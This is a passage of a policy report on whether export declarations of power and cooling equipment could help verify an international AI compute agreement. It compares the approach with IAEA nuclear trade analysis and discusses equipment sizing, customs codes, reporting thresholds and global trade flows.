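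In a state without an Additional Protocol, the Agency can still ask questions and inspect under the state's safeguards agreement, but it cannot request complementary access. The Agency may therefore learn from an exporter's declaration about a location that its inspectors have no right to visit under the Protocol. An equipment exchange would have the same problem if the importing state had joined neither the exchange nor the agreement behind it.

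### What trade analysis has achieved

Goodman and Stern think export declarations are most useful to the Agency in countries it otherwise knows little about, such as states without an Additional Protocol and states with a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine safeguards procedures where there is little or no nuclear material. The declarations also help check a state's first report after it joins the Protocol.

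The dates of exports can be as useful to analysts as the quantities. Analysts can combine declared exports with other trade and procurement data to build a timeline of when a state acquired equipment. Goodman and Stern report that these timelines have occasionally shown when an activity started or stopped, and that some contradicted other information the Agency had received. This is the clearest public evidence that the method can catch a false account. One of the two is a US State Department official and the other is a researcher at a US national laboratory. They name no country and do not say how much the export declarations contributed to the findings.

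The best-known case of covert nuclear trade, Libya's acquisition of centrifuge equipment from a supply network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, is less encouraging. Libya's secret weapons program became public in December 2003. Tarvainen (2009), who headed the IAEA's trade analysis unit, writes in *Unfair Trade* that some governments had been following signs of undeclared activity in Libya for some time. The IAEA had also picked up weak indications but could not tell whether they mattered. Tarvainen concluded that safeguards organized around individual states were poorly suited to suppliers who worked across many of them. The declarations that states make under their safeguards agreements do not contain the data needed to trace such a network.

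The IAEA responded by setting up the unit in November 2004 to gather its information about procurement networks in one place and keep a lasting record of it. In 2006 the unit began asking governments and companies for information that the Protocol does not require, above all about export licenses governments had refused and orders companies had not filled. The IAEA reasoned that a secret program has to buy sensitive items on the open market and will leave traces there. Refused orders are especially useful because no goods move, so the orders don't appear in export declarations or customs records. By the end of 2007 the IAEA had approached about 20 states, and several were already supplying information.

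Marinova says that participating governments pass on the full original details of enquiries their specialist suppliers receive, and that these enquiries may not state the true purpose of the goods. In 2018 the Agency received information about 130 unfilled enquiries. It used these and other data to write 114 trade analysis reports, up from 79 the year before.

Nobody appears to have published a count of export declarations or of the inconsistencies found through them. Some of the most detailed figures come from the 2018 implementation report, which the Agency restricted to official use but a blog later posted. It records 2,613 declarations from 109 states and the European Commission, but does not separate exports from the other subjects the Protocol covers. The totals are a poor measure of trade. Bahrain, which had no nuclear facilities under safeguards, submitted 128 declarations, while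 Germany, with 67 facilities, submitted 73 and South Korea, with 46, submitted 20. Monaco's 13 were probably in large part forms marked "Nothing to declare".

Without those counts, outsiders cannot work out how often a comparison exposes a false declaration, or how many harmless discrepancies analysts investigate for each false declaration they find. Designers of an equipment data exchange would want both figures because harmless discrepancies are probably more common with general-purpose goods.

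### What the checks miss

Some nuclear trade is never declared because states read the list narrowly and leave components out. There is no public estimate of how many components go unreported.

Other items are missing because Annex II is out of date. By 2014, according to slides by Sevini and colleagues, the Nuclear Suppliers Group had lowered the thresholds on its own list to 10 kilograms for zirconium tubes, compared with 500 in the Protocol, and to 1 kilogram for nuclear-grade graphite, compared with 30 metric tons. The group had also added plutonium conversion plants, which are not in Annex II. Governments can report such exports voluntarily, but the reporting form required an Annex II number, so a government with an unlisted item had to choose the nearest section heading and describe the item in the fields below.

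Annex II leaves out dual-use equipment, which creates a larger gap. Janssens, Cojazzi and colleagues (2010), in *Innovation in Safeguards R&D and EU Contributions to Strengthening the Global Safeguards System*, point out that a state can import machine tools and special materials and build a workshop to make nuclear equipment itself. None of those purchases needs to involve an item listed in Annex II. A state that already makes centrifuges legally poses a harder problem, because it can produce more than it declares. Janssens and colleagues suggest looking further back in the supply chain, at purchases of extra machinery or of materials that only a few companies produce.

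Janssens and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that the Protocol concentrates on exports, since an evaluation of a state should depend most on what that state imports. They would like states to declare imports of Annex II items more systematically, perhaps voluntarily. But they consider it unrealistic to expect import declarations for every dual-use item worldwide, and they doubt that longer declarations would easily expose a secret program. They put more faith in better checking, such as searching trade data for unusual quantities, prices or types of goods and following up selected cases. Goodman and Stern are more concerned with updating the lists. The two approaches are compatible, but better checking matters more for an exchange of data on power and cooling equipment, because a complete list of transformers and chillers would be of little use to a body that could not tell which shipments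 to investigate.

Trade data cannot cover every gap in the declarations. Janssens and colleagues note that some countries and regions release no trade data. Tarvainen adds that governments may not know about all relevant activity on their territory, especially in free-trade zones, where controls can be minimal. A government running a secret program will not declare it. If the exporting government is also involved, neither side will declare the sale, and a comparison of their declarations will show no discrepancy.

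Many states also file late or not at all. In 2018, 24 states with an Additional Protocol submitted no declarations, and 17 of them had never made their first one. Another 22 states submitted more than a fifth of their declarations over 40 days late. In each of the five years to 2018, more than 30% of states with a protocol had problems of some kind. Most of the states that had never filed were probably small countries with little to export, but the IAEA cannot tell from a missing declaration alone whether a state is hiding something.

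## Which transformers, turbines and cooling plant would have to be listed?

The minimum size at which a transformer or chiller is worth declaring depends on how much equipment an AI site uses. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs only three large transformers, but dozens of smaller ones and perhaps eighty chillers. Customs codes identify the large transformers fairly well and the cooling equipment badly. All of this equipment also has uses other than AI.

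### The equipment for one site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two formulas for working out a site's power from its chips, which the research group uses to size data centers it finds in satellite images and building permits:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws. The factor of 1.14 allows for equipment outside the AI servers, such as network switches. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's maximum power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

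An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, so the first formula gives 145 MW for 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart use a lower figure of about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, which would make it 120 MW. Servers seldom all run at their maximum together, so 130 MW is a reasonable working figure. The rest follows from it, taking a PUE of 1.2, a power factor of 0.95 and typical sizes for each machine:

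- facility power = 130 MW × 1.2 = 156 MW
- transformer capacity = 156 MW ÷ 0.95 = 164 MVA
- heat to remove = about 143 MW
- chillers = 143 MW ÷ 1.76 MW (500 tons of refrigeration) each = 82
- gas turbines = 156 MW ÷ 40 MW each = 4

Two 100 MVA transformers could carry the whole load, with a third as a spare. The cooling has to remove heat from the power supplies and lights as well as the computers, so Epoch AI puts cooling capacity between IT power and facility power, and 143 MW is the midpoint. The turbines matter only if the site generates its own electricity, and a careful operator would buy a fifth turbine in case one failed.

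Newer chips need less of most of this equipment for the same computing power, but they also need liquid cooling. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200 chips, is typical of the hardware in large AI sites running in 2026. Each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts and does 5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses for comparisons, compared with 1.979 × 10^15 for an H100. About 39,600 B200s, or 550 racks, match the computing power of 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network, which gives 83 MW of IT power for the 550 racks.

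| | 100,000 H100s | 39,600 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 130 MW | 83 MW |
| Facility power | 156 MW | 99 MW |
| Transformer capacity | 164 MVA | 104 MVA |
| Main transformers, with one spare | 3 of 100 MVA | 3 of 60 MVA |
| Transformers of 2.5 MVA beside the buildings | 66 | 42 |
| Air-cooled chillers of 500 tons | 82 | 52 |
| Coolant distribution units of 1 MW | None if air-cooled | Up to 83 |
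| Gas turbines of 40 MW, if there is no grid supply | 4 | 3 |
| Diesel generators of 3 MW, for full backup | 52 | 33 |

The newer site does the same work with 36% less power. That is slower than Scher and Thiergart's figure of about a 1.6-fold increase in computing per watt each year, which would cut the power needed by three quarters in three years. At either rate, a threshold that was right when states signed the agreement would soon be too high.

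The numbers are similar for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building there, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and considers 147 MW the most trustworthy. At that power and a PUE of 1.4, a building could run about 50,000 B200s, equivalent to roughly 127,000 H100s. Satellite images of the site show a substation, rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, and gas turbines.

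The number of cooling units varies far more between designs than the number of transformers. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers beside a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated from the size of their fans that together they could remove 210.5 MW of heat, almost exactly the total given in a permit document. At about 30 MW each, five such towers could replace all 82 chillers at the H100 site, if the climate allowed it to run without chillers. Misidentifying the equipment can also distort estimates. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 GW. A declaration would therefore need to give each machine's type and rated capacity.

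### A draft list

The thresholds below apply to individual machines. Some match cutoffs already used in customs codes, so that a verification body could compare declarations with trade statistics.

| Equipment | Likely customs code | Possible threshold | Main uses other than AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large liquid-filled transformers | 8504.23 | 10 MVA | Grid substations, power plants, smelters, railways |
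| Smaller transformers | 8504.22 if liquid-filled, 8504.34 if dry | 2 MVA | Factories, hospitals, office towers, solar farms |
| Gas turbines | 8411.82 alone, 8502.39 with a generator | 5 MW | Power plants, gas pipelines, oil platforms |
| Diesel generating sets | 8502.13 | 1 MVA | Hospitals, mines, remote towns |
| Chillers | 8418.69, sometimes 8418.61 | 1 MW of cooling | Offices, hotels, chemical and food plants |
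| Large air-conditioning units | 8415 | 100 kW of cooling | Shops, offices, airports |
| Coolant distribution units | 8419.89 | 500 kW of cooling | Supercomputers, other dense servers |
| Cooling towers | 8419.89 | 5 MW of cooling | Power plants, refineries, large buildings |

Diesel generators are on the list because Epoch AI treats them as one of the signs of an AI data center. A row of them usually stands beside the building to provide power if the main supply fails.

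**Transformers** have the most useful codes. The international codes divide liquid-filled transformers, whose coils are insulated and cooled by oil or a similar fluid, at 650 kVA and 10 MVA, so every country's statistics list those above 10 MVA separately. USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States* (2026) splits that class again at 60 and 100 MVA. It also requires both the number of transformers and their total weight, including the oil, tanks and cooling fans. Dividing the weight by the number gives an average weight, which is a rough guide to size.

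Dry transformers use air or solid insulation, and operators often prefer them indoors because they contain no flammable oil. They have their own code in the WCO's *Harmonized System*, 8504.34, which covers all sizes above 500 kVA. A list that included only liquid-filled transformers would miss a site that used dry ones beside its computer halls.

**Gas turbines** have two relevant codes, 8411.81 for those up to 5 MW and 8411.82 for larger ones, according to the tariff published by Saint Lucia Customs. Some tariffs divide these by size again. For example, ifcg.ru's *Code 8411 82 600* covers only turbines between 20 and 50 MW, the range a site with four or five units would probably buy from.

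These codes cover a turbine only when it is shipped without its generator. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Electric Generating Set; Gas Turbine and Electric Generator Imported Together* (1991) dealt with a Siemens turbine and generator that arrived from Germany in the same shipment. Officials agreed with the importer that the two formed a single machine for making electricity, because their shafts bolted together and the turbine could not start without the generator. They therefore classified the pair under heading 8502, for generating sets. The current code, 8502.39, has no size classes, so a 1 MW set and a 300 MW set look the same apart from their price. Wove's *GE LM6000 Industrial Gas Turbine* gives the same two options, turbine alone or generating set, for a popular turbine of just over 40 MW. An exporter can change the code by sending the generator separately.

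A list limited to turbines would also miss gas engines, which are piston engines that burn the same fuel. The US tariff classifies generating sets with these engines under 8502.20, where the highest size class begins at only 75 kVA.

**Cooling equipment** is hardest to find in trade statistics. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Schedule B*, the list of codes for American exports, puts large chillers under 8418.69 along with ice machines, drinking-water coolers and beer dispensers. At ten digits it separates centrifugal, reciprocating and absorption chillers, but none of these lines has a size limit. Screw-compressor chillers, another common type, have no line of their own. Countries also classify chillers differently. kanzei.or.jp's *HS Code 8418.61* shows that Japan has a line for liquid chilling units under the code for heat pumps, so a search on 8418.69 alone would miss some Japanese exports.

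Heading 8415 covers air conditioners, including the air handlers that blow chilled air through a computer hall. Apart from small window and wall units, the US export codes divide air conditioners by size only at about 17.6 kilowatts, so a unit that cools a row of servers can fall in the same class as one on a restaurant roof.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a Coolant Distribution Unit from Mexico* (2024) puts a coolant distribution unit under code 8419.89, for miscellaneous heating and cooling machinery, rather than 8419.50, which covers the heat exchangers such units contain. The importer wanted it classified as an automatic control instrument, but the agency replied that the controller was only one part of a system whose purpose was to change the temperature of a fluid. Within 8419.89, the agency put the unit in a residual class for machines that treat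 "other materials", not in the line for equipment designed for cooling. Code 8419.50 would still cover heat exchangers that a state bought separately to build its own units, but refineries, breweries and ships use so many of them that listing them would probably do more harm than good.

For half of the list, a customs code could not replace a written description of the machine, so exporters would have to declare the rated capacity. The verification body could use trade statistics only to check whether the totals were plausible.

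### How much does each machine prove?

The IAEA grades evidence like this in its Physical Model, a set of documents on the technical routes to weapons material. It lists indicators for each step and rates them strong, medium or weak. Renda, Kim and colleagues explain in *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis* that a strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for an activity, so finding it establishes that activity. A medium indicator is necessary but not sufficient, because other activities need it too. A weak indicator is neither, but may have some connection with the activity. Richard Hooper distinguishes only between signs that establish a nuclear process and signs that suggest it, which groups the medium and weak grades together.

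Transformers as a whole are a medium indicator of a large AI data center. Almost every site needs them, since even one with its own turbines has to lower the voltage for its computers, and Epoch AI expects nearly all such sites to connect to the grid at some point. But any particular size of transformer is a weak indicator, because a designer could replace two 100 MVA units with twenty 10 MVA units, at greater cost and with more wiring. A broader description of transformers on the list would be harder for a data center to avoid, but it would also cover equipment for more substations and factories.

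Gas turbines are a weak candidate for the list, because most sites can take power from the grid. A government also has sources of electricity that never appear in trade records. Scher and Thiergart give the example of naval reactors, which produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts each, and count at least 100 in the United States.

Diesel generators are also weak candidates for the list. An operator who can tolerate an interrupted training run may need very little backup, and Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup capacity than their peak load. Chillers are weak candidates because cooling towers can replace them. Some sites have no obvious external cooling. Amazon's standard data center buildings, for example, have no visible fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips.

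How well coolant distribution units indicate an AI site depends on the chips used there. A site full of GB200 racks cannot run without liquid cooling, so the units are a medium indicator of that kind of site. They are a weak indicator of AI sites in general, because some H100s are air-cooled. The grade will rise if air-cooled AI chips disappear from the market, but a state could keep using the ones it already has.

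None of the equipment is a strong indicator, though the loaded AI rack comes closest. In the debate that Mayhew quotes, Hooper said that the very existence of tritium showed there was nuclear material somewhere, and a GB200 rack likewise shows that somebody has AI chips. But declaring racks would amount to tracking chips, which other proposals already cover.

Several weak indicators can be more informative together. Epoch AI relies on cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation to tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories, and stresses that the three features work in combination. A satellite image shows all three in one place, but export declarations might not, because the transformers may go to a power company's depot and the chillers to a building contractor.

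Mayhew explains that the Protocol's annexes exist to give the Agency a fuller picture of a state's activities, not to control trade. Equipment that is only a weak indicator can still serve that purpose, and governments could declare chillers without putting them under export licensing.

### Is anything especially designed for AI?

Transformers, turbines and chillers would fail any AI version of Annex II's "especially designed or prepared" test. Of the main machines, coolant distribution units are the most likely to pass.

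The cooling unit in the 2024 customs ruling is designed for computers, but not for AI in particular. It pumps fluid to plates beside memory modules, network chips, and "high-power CPU and GPU chips". CPUs are the general-purpose processors found in every computer, while GPUs do most AI work. The unit can also send cooled water to heat exchangers on the back doors of ordinary data center racks.

Liquid cooling for computers is much older than modern AI. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Slip Op. 04-97* (2004) concerned the coolant distribution unit of a mainframe, the Amdahl 5995M. The importers challenged the unit's classification under customs heading 8419, but the court upheld it. U.S. Customs and Border Protection later reached a similar result for a rack-mounted cooling module designed for commercial data centers. Equipment designed specifically for data centers can therefore share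 a customs code with general industrial machinery.

A looser test could work, such as listing equipment "especially designed to cool computer racks by liquid" above a certain capacity. This would exclude equipment for breweries and refineries but cover equipment for AI sites, supercomputers and some conventional data centers. A threshold of 500 kilowatts would be about the heat from four GB200 racks. The entry would need a technical description, as Annex II has for its magnet power supplies, because manufacturers could otherwise sell the same pumps and heat exchangers as general industrial equipment.

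Parts near the chip come closer to passing the strict test. A cold plate, the metal block that carries liquid across the top of a chip, has to fit the layout of a particular circuit board, so one made for a GB200 board has little other use. Customs records would be little help in finding these parts. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a cold plate from China* rejected heading 8419 on the ground that the plate was an interface for the liquid and not a machine. Many plates also never cross a border separately. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) covers a GB300 NVL72, a newer version of the same rack. According to the description the agency received, workers in Mexico install computing trays from Taiwan together with a cooling manifold already full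 of coolant. The finished rack enters the United States under 8471.50, as a computer.

The most specialized cooling parts, such as cold plates, would arrive with the chips, so a state that smuggled the chips could smuggle these parts in the same crate. A well-equipped workshop could probably also machine cold plates. The coolant distribution unit is a better candidate for the list because it is the size of a cabinet and a large site needs dozens.

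### How much of this equipment already goes to data centers?

An unexplained purchase of a large transformer would be suspicious if data centers bought most of those sold worldwide, but if they bought very few, the transformer would probably be for a new substation. Published figures for data centers' share of purchases exist only for gas turbines, and those figures are incomplete.

In October 2025, hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers) held about a third of the paid turbine reservations at GE Vernova, a US manufacturer, according to Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue reaffirms outlook as orders jump*. This figure covers one company's reservations, not deliveries, and probably understates the share of turbines that will supply data centers, since power companies also buy turbines to serve them.

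Later reports do not make clear whether the share has risen. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026), a Russian trade report from November, attributes the growth in GE Vernova's orders mainly to data centers. But Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that the company's chief executive described an increasingly diverse customer base in July. Penrod (2026), in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, reports that executives at its German competitor Siemens Energy likewise pointed to long-term demand from a range of industries. Manufacturers have a reason to stress the variety of their customers when investors worry about an AI slump.

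Jaffe (2026) reports gas turbine backlogs of 116 gigawatts at GE Vernova, 69 at Siemens Energy and 35 for Mitsubishi's large turbines. In one quarter of 2026, manufacturers took new orders for 38 gigawatts, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026). If a third of that was for data centers, it would supply about eighty sites like the one with 100,000 H100s. The four turbines for one secret site would make up 0.4% of the quarter's orders.

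The backlog of gas turbine orders makes it difficult to buy turbines suddenly. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that GE Vernova is taking reservations for delivery in 2031 and that lead times at Siemens Energy run to three years or more. A state that decided to cheat would have to wait, buy somebody else's place in the queue, or find used turbines, so any list should cover second-hand equipment. Export declarations would not show unfilled orders, because they describe goods that have already left.

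For large transformers and chillers, no public estimate of data centers' share appears to exist for either 2025 or 2026. The nearest figure is for GE Vernova's electrical equipment business, which received $900 million in orders for hyperscale data centers in roughly the first nine months of 2025, compared with $600 million in all of 2024, according to Utility Dive. These sums include equipment other than transformers, and they leave out transformers that a power company buys for a substation serving a data center, so even the manufacturers may not know the true share. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer production by 50% by 2030, but it sells to grids everywhere.

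Most data centers are not AI sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to other work, though the AI share has almost certainly grown since then. They also cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW. Each would have bought equipment on the draft list, and the verification body would have to recognize them all as legitimate before it could call a new purchase suspicious.

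### Where to set the thresholds

Thresholds for transformers matter most, because nearly every site needs transformers and their codes already include size. The table shows how many H100s one transformer could power at each level, based on the site calculation's figure of 1.56 kilowatts per chip.

| Declare transformers above | H100s that one could supply | What the threshold would miss | What it would sweep in |
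|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MVA | 61,000 | Both example sites | Power plants, major substations |
| 60 MVA | 37,000 | The B200 example site | City substations, smelters |
| 10 MVA | 6,100 | Data centers with 5,000 H100s | Town substations, railways, wind farms |
| 2.5 MVA | 1,500 | Small clusters | Factories, large hospitals |
| 650 kVA | 400 | A few racks | Supermarkets, apartment blocks |

The highest threshold misses even the largest sites, because operators divide the load among several transformers. Neither example site has a transformer above 100 MVA, although each has the computing power of 100,000 H100s.

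Lowering the threshold to 10 MVA catches both sites and has the practical advantage of matching international code 8504.23. It would still miss Scher and Thiergart's 20 scattered data centers, which would each hold 5,000 H100s and need only about 8 MVA. A threshold low enough to catch them would also cover transformers for ordinary factories and hospitals in every country. No threshold could enforce the limit of 16 H100s in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, because those chips need about 25 kilowatts, less than a supermarket uses.

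For turbines, a threshold of 5 MW fits the existing codes and would cover a unit large enough to power about 3,200 H100s. A buyer could avoid it by using 32 turbines of 4.9 MW each. This would be expensive and conspicuous, but the purchases would appear under 8411.81 or 8502.39 with no declaration to explain them. Cooling is easier to split among smaller units, since the site in the example already uses 82 chillers. With a threshold of 1 MW, the operator could avoid declaring any chillers by buying about 290 units of 500 kW instead.

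Basing the reporting threshold on annual totals would make it harder to avoid declaration by splitting up purchases. Annex II already uses twelve-month totals for zirconium tubes and nuclear-grade graphite. An exporter might have to declare any series of sales that sent more than 20 MVA of transformers or 10 MW of cooling to one site in a year. This would cover the 290 small chillers but exempt most hotels and hospitals. It would not cover 20 separate data centers of 5,000 chips each unless the transformer threshold was well below 8 MVA.

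Renda and colleagues list ways in which states hide nuclear purchases, and several would also defeat reporting by annual total. A state can buy through many suppliers and intermediaries, mix its orders with legitimate ones, or divert equipment from a legitimate user. Diversion is especially easy with transformers. A national power company that orders forty for new substations could send three to a secret site, and the exporter's declarations would still have been accurate when filed.

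## How much of this equipment crosses a border?

Most large transformers stay in the country where they are made. Christoffersen (2025), in *Quantifying global power transformer demand and supply amid accelerated grid modernization*, compared customs data with estimated demand and found that international trade met about 13% of world demand for transformers above 10 MVA in 2023. Export declarations would not cover the rest. The share also varies widely by country, since the United States imports most of its large transformers and China imports almost none.

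### Who makes and who trades

Christoffersen, an analyst at the research firm Rystad Energy, counted 324 factories that make transformers above 10 MVA, run by 196 companies in 51 countries. Asia has nearly 60% of the production capacity, and half of that is in China. About 130 companies can build units above 100 MVA, so a buyer could choose from many suppliers for the three main transformers of the 100,000-chip site in the previous section.

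The Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC), a website that compiles trade statistics, ranks exporters and importers by customs code. The table uses OEC's pages *850423 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)* for large liquid-filled transformers, *850434 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)* for dry ones and *841182 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)* for gas turbines. All figures are for 2023 unless marked otherwise.

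| Equipment | Leading exporters | Leading importers |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA | China $1.55 billion, South Korea $523 million, Mexico $493 million, Türkiye $481 million, Germany $397 million | United States $1.91 billion, Russia $312 million, Saudi Arabia $267 million, United Kingdom $217 million, Germany $197 million |
| Dry and other transformers above 500 kVA | China $520 million, Italy $282 million, Germany $174 million, South Korea $170 million, Mexico $97 million | United States $333 million, Germany $147 million, Thailand $97 million, Denmark $65 million, United Kingdom $58 million |
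| Gas turbines above 5 MW, without generators | United States $2.35 billion, United Kingdom $515 million, Germany $497 million, France $471 million, Italy $393 million | United States (largest in 2022) |
| Large chillers | No separate figures | No separate figures |

A single year's ranking can mislead. Russia's imports of large transformers rose from about $18 million in 2022 to $312 million in 2023, which took it to second place.

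Estimates of the size of the trade differ by a factor of two. OEC puts world trade in large liquid-filled transformers at $6.56 billion in 2023. The International Energy Agency (IEA, not the nuclear IAEA) gives $13.5 billion for the same class and year in *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). The higher figure most likely counts each sale twice, as both an export and an import. The IEA says China accounted for a quarter of the trade, which would be $3.4 billion, but the scale on its own chart of exporters stops at $2 billion. China's $1.55 billion is about a quarter of OEC's total. Christoffersen's 13% also fits the lower figure, since together they imply world demand of about $50 billion, close to Rystad's estimate of $53 billion for 2025.

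Trade has grown a great deal since 2023. South Korea exported $1.04 billion of transformers above 10 MVA in the first ten months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Large and Medium Transformer Exports Surpass USD 1 Billion*. Hong (2026) reports in *중대형 변압기 수출 55% 급증⋯美 전력망 수요에 K전력기기 출하 확대* that the country's exports of medium and large transformers, a category that includes some smaller products, came to $2.36 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. Part of the growth comes from higher prices. In the first ten months of 2025, the value of Korea's large transformer exports rose by more than 30%, but their weight rose by only about 4%. An analyst measuring how much capacity a country had bought would need declared MVA, because dollar values would exaggerate the increase.

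Gas turbines come from far fewer companies. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have taken about 90% of orders for heavy-duty models since 2015, according to Argus Media. OEC puts international trade in turbines above 5 MW at $6.23 billion, excluding those shipped with a generator, which are recorded under another code.

Trade in turbine parts was worth $20.7 billion in 2022, according to OEC, more than three times the trade in whole turbines above 5 MW that year. A list limited to complete machines would miss a factory that assembled turbines from imported parts. But most of the parts are probably spares for turbines already running, so adding them to the list would cover many repairs for each new machine.

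There seem to be no public trade figures for large chillers, because they have no customs code of their own. The best-known makers include Carrier and Trane of the United States, Daikin of Japan and Midea of China. Several have factories in more than one country, including China, so many buyers can get a chiller without importing it.

### The United States buys abroad

Wood Mackenzie's *Power transformers and distribution transformers will face supply deficits* estimates that imports would make up 80% of the US supply of power transformers in 2025 and 50% of the supply of distribution transformers, the smaller units near the customer. These figures cover all buyers, not just data centers. But the IEA notes that industrial buyers often use the same suppliers as grid companies, so the main transformers at a US AI data center would probably be imported too.

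The figure for smaller transformers is less certain. The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, puts imports at 25% to 30% in *Electricity Distribution Transformers*, about half of Wood Mackenzie's estimate. The two may define the class differently or count different things. The Service adds that US factories import between half and three-quarters of the cores they use. The core is the block of steel inside the coils that carries the magnetic field. A transformer assembled in Ohio around a Mexican core would not appear in any export declaration unless cores were on the list.

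Reports on large transformers bound for the United States would come mainly from its main suppliers, Mexico, South Korea and Europe. *Korea's power equipment exports double in past 5 years* (Nam, 2026) reports that Korean products made up 15.6% of US substation equipment imports in 2025, up from 4.4% in 2020 and second to Mexico's share. China matters more for small transformers, supplying over half of US imports of low-voltage units, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025). If China stayed out of the exchange, the other members would still have data on most of the large transformers reaching the United States, but would lack data on many of the small ones.

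This visibility is likely to decrease because manufacturers are building factories inside the United States. A presidential determination in the Federal Register describes "an overreliance on imported equipment" for the grid as a risk to national defense. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* lists a Siemens Energy plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, due to start production in early 2027, and a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia that will be the nation's largest for big transformers by 2028. *히타치·지멘스 美 증설 러시…K변압기, 2030년 진짜 승부* (Hong, 2026) reports that Hitachi Energy is also spending $528 million on a factory in Mississippi that will open in 2029. *Power equipment makers race to expand US capacity amid AI boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that HD Hyundai Electric's expansion in Alabama, due for completion in April 2027, will raise its capacity there for the highest-voltage units by about half.

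Whether a transformer counts as an export can depend only on which of a manufacturer's plants builds it. In September 2026 the Korean manufacturer Hyosung Heavy Industries announced $277 million in orders for very-high-voltage transformers from two big American technology companies (Lee, 2026, *Hyosung Heavy Industries secures $277 mil. in US Big Tech orders*). South Korea would declare any that Hyosung builds in Korea, because they will be exports, but not any that it builds for the same customers and sites at its plant in Memphis, Tennessee.

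Gas turbines are the reverse case, because the United States is the largest exporter. Its government would be the main source of reports on other countries' purchases, but it would not have to report a GE Vernova turbine shipped from an American factory to an American data center. Although the United States was also the largest importer in 2022, according to OEC data, foreign reports would cover only part of its purchases.

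### China mostly supplies itself

Chinese factories produced transformers worth more than 300 billion yuan in 2025, according to Transformer Technology's *China's Transformer Output Exceeds $43.5 Billion in 2025* (2026). Exports came to 64.6 billion yuan, according to customs data reported in Pan's *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (2026). If the two figures cover the same goods, about a fifth of the output by value was exported and 235 billion yuan's worth stayed in China. Exports rose another 22.5% in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a customs official quoted in Global Times' *Chinese companies provide reliable products, solutions to meet rising global demand* (2026), but even several years of such growth would leave a very large home market.

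China imports very few transformers above 10 MVA. OEC gives both its exports and its exports minus imports in this class as $1.55 billion for 2023, so its imports were too small to change the rounded figure. A Chinese data center could therefore buy all its main transformers domestically, and no foreign government would have an export to declare. China itself would declare many exports, which would help the verification body look for undeclared data centers in the countries that buy from it.

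China is less independent in gas turbines. *Leading three manufacturers providing two-thirds of turbines for gas-fired power plants* (Martos, 2024) found that GE Vernova, directly or through a joint venture with Harbin Electric, was supplying 39% of the turbines for gas plants then under construction in China. Dongfang Electric, Mitsubishi's partner, accounted for nearly another 25%. Export declarations would cover imported turbines but not those the joint ventures built in China.

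The dependence is weakest in the sizes that matter here. Jiemian's *Global gas turbine capacity shifts toward China as demand surges* reports that Chinese makers still lag in the largest models and that joint venture terms often restricted their exports. But in November 2025, Dongfang exported a Chinese-developed 50 MW-class turbine to Kazakhstan. That turbine is slightly larger than the 40 MW units in the example site.

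An AI agreement would most need to cover the United States and China, and an exchange limited to exports would therefore cover them unequally. It would show much of the large electrical equipment entering the United States but almost none of the equipment that Chinese data centers buy.

### The Gulf states are easier to see

Saudi Arabia imported $267 million of large transformers in 2023 and exported about $15 million. The United Arab Emirates increased its imports by $107 million that year. OEC does not list it among the top five importers, so its total was between $107 million and $197 million. These figures do not measure how much either country makes for its own use, but CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair, describes the Middle East and Africa as one of the two regions with the worst transformer shortages, because demand has outgrown local manufacturing.

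An exchange would work best in countries like these. A new site in the Emirates would probably need transformers from China, Korea, Türkiye or Europe, and the seller's government would report the rating, the buyer and the address. An order for 300 MVA of transformers would also stand out more in the smaller Emirati market than in China's, though most of the reports would still be about equipment for the Gulf's own power grids.

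Coverage would depend on which exporting countries joined. A buyer that could choose among the suppliers in the table would need only one large exporter outside the exchange to keep its purchases out of the shared data. China sold nearly a quarter of the large transformers traded in 2023, so without China the exchange would have a serious gap even in the Gulf.

Saudi Arabia is also starting to produce gas turbines. Martos reports that a joint venture between GE Vernova and the Saudi company Dussur has completed its first H-class turbine in the kingdom. H-class turbines produce hundreds of megawatts and suit national power stations, so the factory doesn't yet supply the smaller turbines that a data center would probably use.

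### What factories would have to declare

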